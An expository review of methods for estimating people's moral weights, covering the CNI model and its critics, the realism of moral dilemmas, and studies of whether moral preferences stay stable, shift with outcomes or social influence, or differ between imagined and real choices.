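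Among 734 Chinese participants, feeling socially isolated had almost no correlation with choosing to help others at one's own expense (0.05). Yet isolation was associated with a stronger altruistic tendency (0.27) and a weaker tendency to accept proposals (−0.11). Readily telling others about one's troubles showed a similar pattern, with correlations of −0.01, 0.19 and −0.14. In both cases, reluctance to accept proposals seems to have partly offset the effect of stronger altruism on people's choices.

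In the study's tables, women had a stronger egoistic tendency than men and a slightly weaker tendency to accept proposals, but the sexes did not differ clearly in altruistic tendency.

The costly altruistic choice correlated more strongly with the general tendency to accept proposals (0.61) than with the altruistic tendency (0.55). These figures are less informative than they seem, because both tendencies are calculated partly from the costly choice itself. The general tendency also does not exactly measure a preference for action. In one version of the smoking scenario, the proposed behavior is to remain silent, so a participant who accepts it is choosing to do nothing.

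### Does the order of the tree matter?

Suppose someone is 30 percentage points more likely to act when acting does more good than harm, and also 30 points more likely to act when a norm requires the act than when it forbids it. The CNI model, a tree with consequences first, gives C = 0.3 and N = 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. A tree with norms first gives N = 0.3 and C of about 0.43. Both trees fit the answers equally well, so the choice of tree determines whether the person appears more sensitive to norms or to consequences.

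Gawronski and Ng reply that the parameters describe patterns in people's answers, not the order of their thoughts. They also report that a reanalysis of the original data, with norms placed first in the tree, replicated every result. This is a good defence of comparisons between groups, such as men and women. It does not help an observer who wants to know whether norms or consequences count for more with one person, because the order of the tree can determine the answer.

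The CAN algorithm avoids the problem by giving 0.3 for both. Gawronski and Ng say its weakness is that its three scores often correlate strongly, so an effect on one can appear as an effect on another unless the researcher controls for this. In the worked example, raising N to 0.875 with I fixed at 0.6 moves A from 0.46 to 0.49, although the person's preference for inaction has not changed.

Feng and Liu (2022), in *Resolving the Limitations of the CNI Model in Moral Decision Making*, add that the CNI model doesn't allow negative sensitivity to norms or consequences, so it can overestimate both sensitivities when some people answer against norms or consequences. They reanalysed a study of whether people respond differently to dilemmas in a foreign language, and concluded that the CNI model made a false positive more likely. Gawronski and Ng pooled the foreign-language studies using the CNI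 model and found no significant effect on any parameter, so the original finding was at least not robust.

### Answers that go against both norms and consequences

When the model fits exactly, the equations for p2 and p3 give another formula for I:

I = (1 − p3) / [(1 − p3) + p2]

In the worked example, the person fails to act in 24 per cent of cases where both the norm and the consequences favour acting, and acts in 16 per cent of cases where both oppose it. Failures to act therefore make up 24 of the combined 40 points, or 0.6. Baron and Goodwin, two critics of the model, call answers that go against both the norm and the consequences "perverse", and suspect that many come from people who understood the dilemma differently. In one case, a surgeon could kill a comatose patient, who will die anyway, to give organs to five people with "health problems". The researchers meant the harm to outweigh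 the benefits, but a participant might reasonably assume that anyone who needs a transplant is seriously ill.

Gawronski and Ng object to the word "perverse" because omission bias can explain why someone fails to act even when everything favours acting. They also say that the model only records whether answers follow the described norms and consequences, so it doesn't matter whether participants think about the dilemmas in those terms. That reply is adequate for describing behaviour but not for inferring weights, because someone who believes the five are dying is responding to a different choice from the one the researcher recorded.

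They do concede that the model can't estimate I reliably for people who never give such answers. This may help explain why I is the least stable parameter. Over a month, people's scores correlated with their earlier scores at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only 0.41 for I.

### Reluctance to act or stronger prohibitions

The CNI model assumes that norms have the same influence when they forbid an act as when they require one, but many people think that killing is worse than failing to save. Suppose someone has no preference for inaction (I = 0.5) but has an N of 0.6 for prohibitions and 0.4 for requirements. With C at 0.2, the four probabilities of acting are 36, 16, 76 and 56 per cent, the same as for the person in the worked example with an N of 0.5 and an I of 0.6.

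Choices in the four versions therefore can't separate reluctance to act from a belief that prohibitions are stricter than requirements. Gawronski and Ng accept that the parameter I includes this asymmetry, and that a high I could come from the rule "first, do no harm", from an emotional aversion to causing harm, or from a reluctance to act that has nothing to do with morality. Any of these could also explain the effects of mental load and stress.

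Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tried to measure the influence of prohibitions and requirements separately by letting participants skip dilemmas. Unexpectedly, they found that requirements had more influence. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the option to skip distorted the answers, since 74 per cent of the skips were in dilemmas where norms and consequences conflict. Their doubt is reasonable, but the assumption that both kinds of norm have equal influence remains untested in the original design.

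Another alternative, the proCNI model, varies whether action or inaction is the default, so it measures resistance to changing what is already happening. Like process dissociation, though, it has difficulty separating norms from a general preference for inaction, because it includes only prohibitions.

### How realistic are the dilemmas?

Critics have long complained that trolley cases are too strange to reveal much about ordinary morality. The CNI dilemmas come from real controversies, such as whether to bring an American doctor with Ebola home for treatment, but hardly any participants have run a hospital, and their choices are hypothetical. The everyday scenarios are more familiar, though even in those that Xie and colleagues kept, 11 to 44 per cent of raters disagreed with the researchers about who would benefit.

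Some evidence suggests that the answers relate to conduct. In two studies, Americans predicted 70 coin tosses and reported their own scores, which let them lie for money. People with a higher N appeared to cheat less, whether the money was for themselves or a charity. People with a higher C did not cheat more for the charity, although concern for the greater good might have led them to. These results support the link between N and following norms, but lying about coin tosses is quite different from deciding whether to sacrifice a life.

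### What to add to a study of weights

Let n be 1 if a norm requires an act and −1 if it forbids it, and let c be 1 if the benefits of acting are above the costs and −1 if they are below. If a is reluctance to act, a simple choice model is

log-odds of acting = −a + b_N × n + b_C × c

In every standard sacrifice, n is −1 and c is 1, so the log-odds are always b_C − b_N − a. We can't separate the three terms using these cases alone, just as we can't separate the weights of duties that always appear together. We can estimate b_C by varying the consequences, and b_N and a by adding cases where the norm requires the act, provided that prohibitions and requirements count equally.

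To drop that proviso, the study needs cases where no norm applies. In those cases n is 0, and the log-odds average −a over the two levels of c. The observer can then measure prohibitions and requirements separately. In the clinician example, the patient could forbid disclosure, ask for it or have no preference, and in each condition the information could do the relative more good than harm or the reverse. If the clinician is reluctant to speak even when the patient has no preference, that reluctance does not come from concern for the patient's wishes.

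The clinician's silence could still be a habit. To check, the observer could include cases where the clinic will send the result automatically unless the clinician stops it. Reluctance to act would then lead to disclosure, while a habit of withholding results would still lead to secrecy if it carries over to the new procedure. Allowing a disclosure may seem less serious to the clinician than making one, so these cases should supplement the others rather than replace them.

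The study should also ask participants what they think each act would cause, and present enough cases to estimate a for each person. Liu and Liao note that the original set of 24 dilemmas was too small for reliable individual estimates. Later researchers doubled it to 48, and Gawronski and Ng now recommend 44 of these, after one dilemma did not consistently show the intended effect of norms.

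## Whether moral weights are stable

Estimating one person's weights takes dozens of choices, and all the methods described so far pool those choices as if a single set of weights had produced them. The consistency tests on the war dilemma compared answers within one round of questions, so they don't settle whether that is true. A person's weights could change from one week to the next, after a choice turns out badly, or when the choice is real instead of imaginary.

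### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the number of people who depended on them. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a new order. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

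When nearly everyone agreed on which patient should come first, each person gave the same answer to a repeated pair about 99 per cent of the time. On the three controversial pairs in the second study, people gave their own most common answer 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any repeated pair.

This measure makes people look more consistent than a direct comparison of two answers would. If someone has an 86 per cent chance of picking patient A each time, independently of their other answers, two of their answers will differ 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The average rate of differing answers across participants would be lower, because their scores ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. But participants were not answering at random, since someone who chose by coin toss 20 times would score only about 59 per cent on average.

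*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the same kind, analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when each patient was better than the other in several respects. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar result for trolley-type dilemmas from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who found that 8 to 20 per cent of participants switched between approving and rejecting a sacrifice.

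Haste probably doesn't explain why people reversed their choices. On one controversial pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds on answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the others. When asked to confirm each choice, people went back less than 2 per cent of the time. Reversals were most common when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals.

### Noise or changing weights

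Fixed weights with a noisy choice rule would produce the same pattern. For the clinician whose weights for confidentiality and harm have a ratio of 3, with β = 4, two answers to the same case would differ 50 per cent of the time at h = 3, 21 per cent at h = 5 and almost never at h = 10. Reversals in close cases are therefore not evidence that the weights have changed.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for change more directly by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person made the same prediction for about 80 per cent of pairs. Models of different people did so for 73 to 75 per cent, so participants seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. However, the researchers fitted each single-session model to only 60 answers, whereas they used all of a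 person's sessions for the models that compared different people. Models fitted to fewer answers are less accurate and their predictions match less often, so the comparison probably understates how much people agree with themselves.

As a benchmark, Boerstler and colleagues simulated respondents who followed a fixed lexical order without error. These respondents' session models agreed on 88 per cent of pairs, and the researchers take the gap between 80 and 88 per cent as evidence that real people changed how they decided. But a person with fixed weights and noisy choices would also fall short of 88 per cent. A fairer benchmark would give the simulated respondents fixed weights and as much noise as the real participants had.

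The time between sessions provides better evidence. If people's choices are only noisy, sessions ten days apart should agree as much as sessions one day apart, but if their weights drift, sessions further apart should agree less. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12, so most people's weights probably changed little over two weeks.

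Some people may have changed more. 153 participants were below the median both in how consistently they answered repeated pairs and in how well the models from their different sessions agreed. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the group above both medians. For the less stable group, predictions also tended to get worse as more time passed after the training session. This trend was clear for three of the four training sessions and marginal for the other. This is some evidence of drift, but the researchers selected the group partly for having unstable models, so the result doesn't show how common drift is. They also report that the importance of each feature shifted a great deal in this group, but their measure adds up squared changes from session to session, so it would grow over time even if all the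 changes were noise.

Repeating a case within a session would help distinguish noisy choices from changing weights. One clinician might have a constant ratio of 3 but choose noisily, while another never errs but has a ratio of 2 in some weeks and 4 in others. At h = 3, both speak about half the time. The first will often give two different answers on the same day, while the second's answers will differ only between weeks. Keswani and colleagues showed each repeated pair twice per session, which allows this comparison, but their stability scores combine repetitions within and between sessions.

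Even a real change can be hard to interpret. The participants with steady answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them. Asking people for their reasons could help, but it can also change their answers. In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents mattered when the interviewer asked them why.

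### Learning from how choices turn out

Outcomes can also change people's choices. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) ran four experiments with 2,328 participants in total. Each person faced 13 realistic dilemmas between following a moral rule and doing what seemed to bring the greatest benefit, and read what happened after each choice. In one condition, cost–benefit choices always turned out well and rule-following always turned out badly, and in the other, the reverse was true. The rule required action in some dilemmas and inaction in others, so always acting would not guarantee success.

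In the first experiment, when cost–benefit choices succeeded, the share of participants making them rose from 52 per cent in the first dilemma to 68 per cent in the last. When rule-following succeeded, the share fell from 56 to 44 per cent. The two groups then differed by 0.56 standard deviations on a questionnaire about sacrificing some people for the greater good. In the second and third experiments, the differences on this questionnaire were 0.42 and 0.52, while those on a questionnaire about deontological beliefs were smaller, at 0.17 and 0.20.

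The effect on real donations was weaker. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between a charity promoting trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers and one supporting conventional medical research. Those who had seen cost–benefit choices succeed gave the first charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 in the other group, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. The third experiment had twice as many participants and two more donation decisions, but did not detect an effect across the whole sample.

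Maier and colleagues also compared models of what people had learned. In one, people estimate how likely each strategy is to turn out well. Someone who starts by imagining one good and one bad result, and then sees a strategy succeed three times, would put its chance of success at (1 + 3) / (2 + 3), or 80 per cent. In another, learning is model-free, and people store a single value for each strategy. Two more models apply the same kinds of learning to acting and not acting, whichever strategy recommends them. The table gives the estimated percentage of participants who relied on each model in the second, third and fourth experiments.

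| What people learn | Cost–benefit choices succeed | Rule-following succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| How likely each strategy is to turn out well | 79, 87, 74 | 19, 32, 40 |
| A stored value for each strategy | 8, 3, 8 | 10, 4, 1 |
| How likely acting or not acting is to turn out well | 4, 4, 9 | 62, 56, 50 |
| A stored value for acting and for not acting | 3, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| Nothing | 7, 3, 5 | 6, 4, 6 |

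People learned mostly about strategies when cost–benefit choices succeeded, but mostly about acting when following rules did. Maier and colleagues suggest this is because there is one cost–benefit strategy but many rules. A good result from telling the truth, for example, teaches little about whether to obey a rule against killing.

The learning carried over to other tasks mainly among people who learned about strategies. In the fourth experiment, it affected their questionnaire answers and donations in what looked like an unrelated study by other researchers, about two hours later on average. They were therefore probably not just trying to please the experimenters, but the experiment does not show that the change lasts for days or weeks.

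It is also unclear whether the participants' moral weights changed. When the researchers asked about new dilemmas, participants who had seen cost–benefit choices succeed also expected such choices to have better results. They may have cared about rules and outcomes as much as before but changed their beliefs about what breaking a rule would achieve.

A clinician could change in the same way. Suppose confidentiality weighs twice as much as a unit of harm, and the clinician thinks a warning has a 50 per cent chance of preventing h units of harm. Speaking is then worthwhile when 0.5 × h is above 2, which means h is above 4. After several successful warnings, the clinician raises the estimate to 80 per cent and speaks when h is above 2.5. An observer who assumed that warnings always work would think the ratio had fallen from 4 to 2.5, although it was 2 throughout. To avoid this mistake, the observer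 has to ask what the clinician expects each time, or use cases where the chance of success is known.

Maier and colleagues conclude that at most 5 per cent of people are strictly deontological, because at least 95 per cent learned from outcomes in some way. This seems too strong, because the 95 per cent includes people who learned only about acting or not acting, and because the dilemmas were imaginary. A person who adapts to invented outcomes might still refuse to break an important rule in real life.

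### New rules and other people's views

People can also pick up a new rule within minutes. In the first experiment of *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), 130 participants repeatedly chose which of two groups of hostages to save. Each group appeared as a die with small human figures inside its spots. The groups were always the same size, but one die had fewer spots with more people in each. During 30 practice choices, some participants saw "correct" when they chose the die with fewer spots, and others when they chose the die with more. A control group got no feedback. The other participants learned their rule and kept using it in 20 further choices without feedback.

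In a second experiment, participants dropped the learned rule when it conflicted with saving more people. The researchers see this as evidence that people's moral concepts are always under construction, but the result is also consistent with stable weights. When both groups are the same size, even a tiny weight on the number of spots can decide the choice. A participant could have acquired such a weight without changing how much they cared about lives. Some may not have treated the rule as moral, since they could have taken "correct" to mean only what the experimenter wanted.

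Other people's opinions may bias a person's choice without changing the person's values, or they may change the values themselves. Calcott and Cushman (2025), in *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection*, call these effects "decision biasing" and "value shaping". They compared models of both and found that value shaping better explained why changes in moral choices persisted.

Suppose colleagues who favour disclosure lower the clinician's switching point, the level of harm at which the clinician starts speaking, from 3 to 2. If they have only biased the clinician's choices, the switching point should return to 3 once the clinician no longer hears their views, but if they have changed the clinician's values, it should stay at 2. A habit of speaking could also keep it near 2 for a while, so the observer would need to keep watching long enough for the habit to fade.

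### Imaginary and real choices

Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices, so weights that are stable from week to week could still change when the consequences are real. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave participants a set of imaginary dilemmas, then had them decide whether to give one mouse an electric shock or let five other mice receive it. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know this. A separate group only imagined the choice about the mice.

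People's answers to the earlier dilemmas predicted some of their thoughts and feelings about the real case, but not what they did in it. People who only imagined the mice were twice as likely to refrain from shocking the single mouse as people who faced the real case. An observer relying on the imagined choices would probably overestimate how many people would refrain in practice. But refraining also meant doing nothing, so part of the difference could come from reluctance to act.

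*Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019), a reply to several critics, points out that the earlier answers to dilemmas about people did predict the imaginary choice about mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14. The real-life study had a 97 per cent chance of detecting an association that strong. This is a good reply to the possible objection that a dilemma about people should not be expected to predict a choice about mice. However, the hypothetical group was smaller, so its odds ratio was less certain, and the study could easily have missed a weaker link between imagined and real choices.

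Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved the trolley problem into a more familiar setting, and the effect of the decision-maker's role on people's judgements reversed. They also turned some scenarios into real laboratory decisions. Psyche's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* describes a newer study in which hundreds of people answered traditional dilemmas and, two weeks later, faced a real choice about giving electric shocks. This design avoids the switch from people to mice. A comparison group that answered imaginary dilemmas both times would show how much people's answers change over two weeks even without a real choice.

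Some laboratory tasks measure the weight of harm through many real choices instead of one. In experiments that Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe, people chose between amounts of money for themselves and numbers of painful shocks for themselves or a stranger. The model gives the more harmful option, with Δm more money and Δs more shocks, the value

V(harm) = (1 − κ) × Δm − κ × Δs

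where κ here is the person's aversion to harm, not the strength of a habit. The person is indifferent when the extra money per shock equals κ / (1 − κ). Someone with a κ of 0.3 for their own pain and 0.4 for a stranger's would therefore need about 0.43 units of money per shock to themselves and 0.67 per shock to the stranger. On average, people did require more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves.

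This may be because money was worth less to them when they earned it by hurting a stranger, rather than because they gave the stranger's pain more weight. In people who showed the largest difference, a brain region involved in valuation responded less to money earned by hurting someone else, but no region's response to pain showed a matching difference. If the way they earned the money did change its value to them, an observer could not assume that money has the same weight when it comes from a harmless source.

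Some differences between people carry over from one task to another. Participants who were more averse to harming strangers also gave more weight to harm, and less to profit, when they judged how blameworthy other people's choices were. These experiments set a duty against self-interest, so they do not show whether the way people weigh two duties against each other also carries over.

### When changing answers follow a stable pattern

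A person's answers may change because the situation has changed, even if the principle behind them is the same. Chen, Williams and colleagues, in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, give the example of staff at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, who could not evacuate all their patients after a storm. Over several days, they moved from prioritizing the most vulnerable to seeking the greatest overall benefit. An observer who pooled all their decisions would get an average of the two approaches and miss the reason for the change.

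Chen and colleagues model this kind of change in decisions about who should receive a scarce cure in an epidemic. Let x_i be the share of group i that has already received it. The value of the overall allocation is

sum of w_i × min(x_i, c_i) over all groups

Each group has a weight w_i and a threshold c_i. Curing more of a group adds value only until the cured share reaches the threshold. Suppose caregivers have a weight of 3 and a threshold of 40 per cent, while elderly people have a weight of 2 and a threshold of 80 per cent. If a dose raises the cured share of either group by the same amount, caregivers come first until 40 per cent of them are cured, and then elderly people do. The ranking reverses even though the weights and thresholds stay the same.

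The researchers estimated six weights and six thresholds for each of 33 people from their answers to 20 questions. On average, caregivers had the highest priority when few people had received the cure, while elderly people and those who had followed public health advice gained priority later. Participants' written reasons were broadly consistent with the estimates. But the sample was too small for statistical significance, and 20 answers per person are few for estimating 12 numbers.

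Chen and colleagues also note that the average value of curing more of a group levelled off, as one would expect if each extra cure mattered less to people. But with positive weights, their formula cannot produce a curve that gets steeper, so the shape is weak evidence about what people thought.

The idea that people respond consistently to history is plausible, but if weights could depend on every detail of the past, each choice could have its own weights and no record would contradict the model. An observer should specify in advance which parts of the history matter and test the model on new choices. In the example, the model predicts that the person will put caregivers first again in a new epidemic where few of them have received the cure. If the person still puts elderly people first, something other than the recorded shares has changed.

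### Modelling weights that change

An observer who expects moral weights to change gradually can use a model in which they drift from session to session. Before each session, the observer keeps the previous estimate but treats it as less certain. The new choices then change the estimate, and they change it more when the earlier evidence is weak or drift is likely.

Suppose the estimate of the clinician's ratio from earlier sessions is 3, with a variance of 0.25, and the estimate from a new session alone is 4, with a variance of 0.5. If the ratio cannot change, weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives a combined estimate of about 3.3. If the ratio may have drifted since the last session, and the drift has a variance of 0.25, the old estimate's variance rises to 0.5. The two estimates then get equal weight, and the combined estimate is 3.5.

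Yu and colleagues describe a more elaborate model of this kind, in which participants learn how averse another person is to causing harm. After each choice, the estimate changes by the prediction error multiplied by the current uncertainty. In laboratory studies, the model explained 87 per cent of the variation in participants' predictions and outperformed a model with a fixed learning rate. An observer could use the same method to track a clinician's weights, though the experiments tested it only as a description of how participants formed beliefs.

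With few data, such a model can detect only large changes in the weights. In the earlier example with harms of 2 and 5, suppose the observer has 10 cases at each level in each of two sessions. The ratio would have to change by about 1.6 before a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change excluded zero. With 100 cases at each level, a change of about 0.5 would be enough. Few people will answer 200 similar dilemmas in one sitting, so an observer usually has to combine information across people or assume that weights change slowly. The observer should also estimate β separately for each session, since tiredness could make choices noisier without changing the ratio.

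Different causes of change call for different data:

| Possible cause | Data the observer needs | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choices | The same cases, repeated within and between sessions | Answers differ as often within a session as between sessions |
| Gradual drift | Many sessions at different intervals | Agreement falls as the interval grows |
| Learning from outcomes | The result of each choice and what the person expected | Choices change after good or bad results |
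| Response to context | A record of the context, including a return to an earlier one | Earlier answers return with the earlier context |

Some common remedies work for only one of these causes. Giving recent choices more influence helps when a person has changed their mind, as Keswani and colleagues note, but it wastes good data when the earlier answers were only noisy. Methods designed to ignore noise may discard the first signs of a real change. Choosing the most informative questions also has a drawback, because those are the close cases, where answers vary most. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore advises researchers to estimate how much people's answers will vary before relying on such questions.
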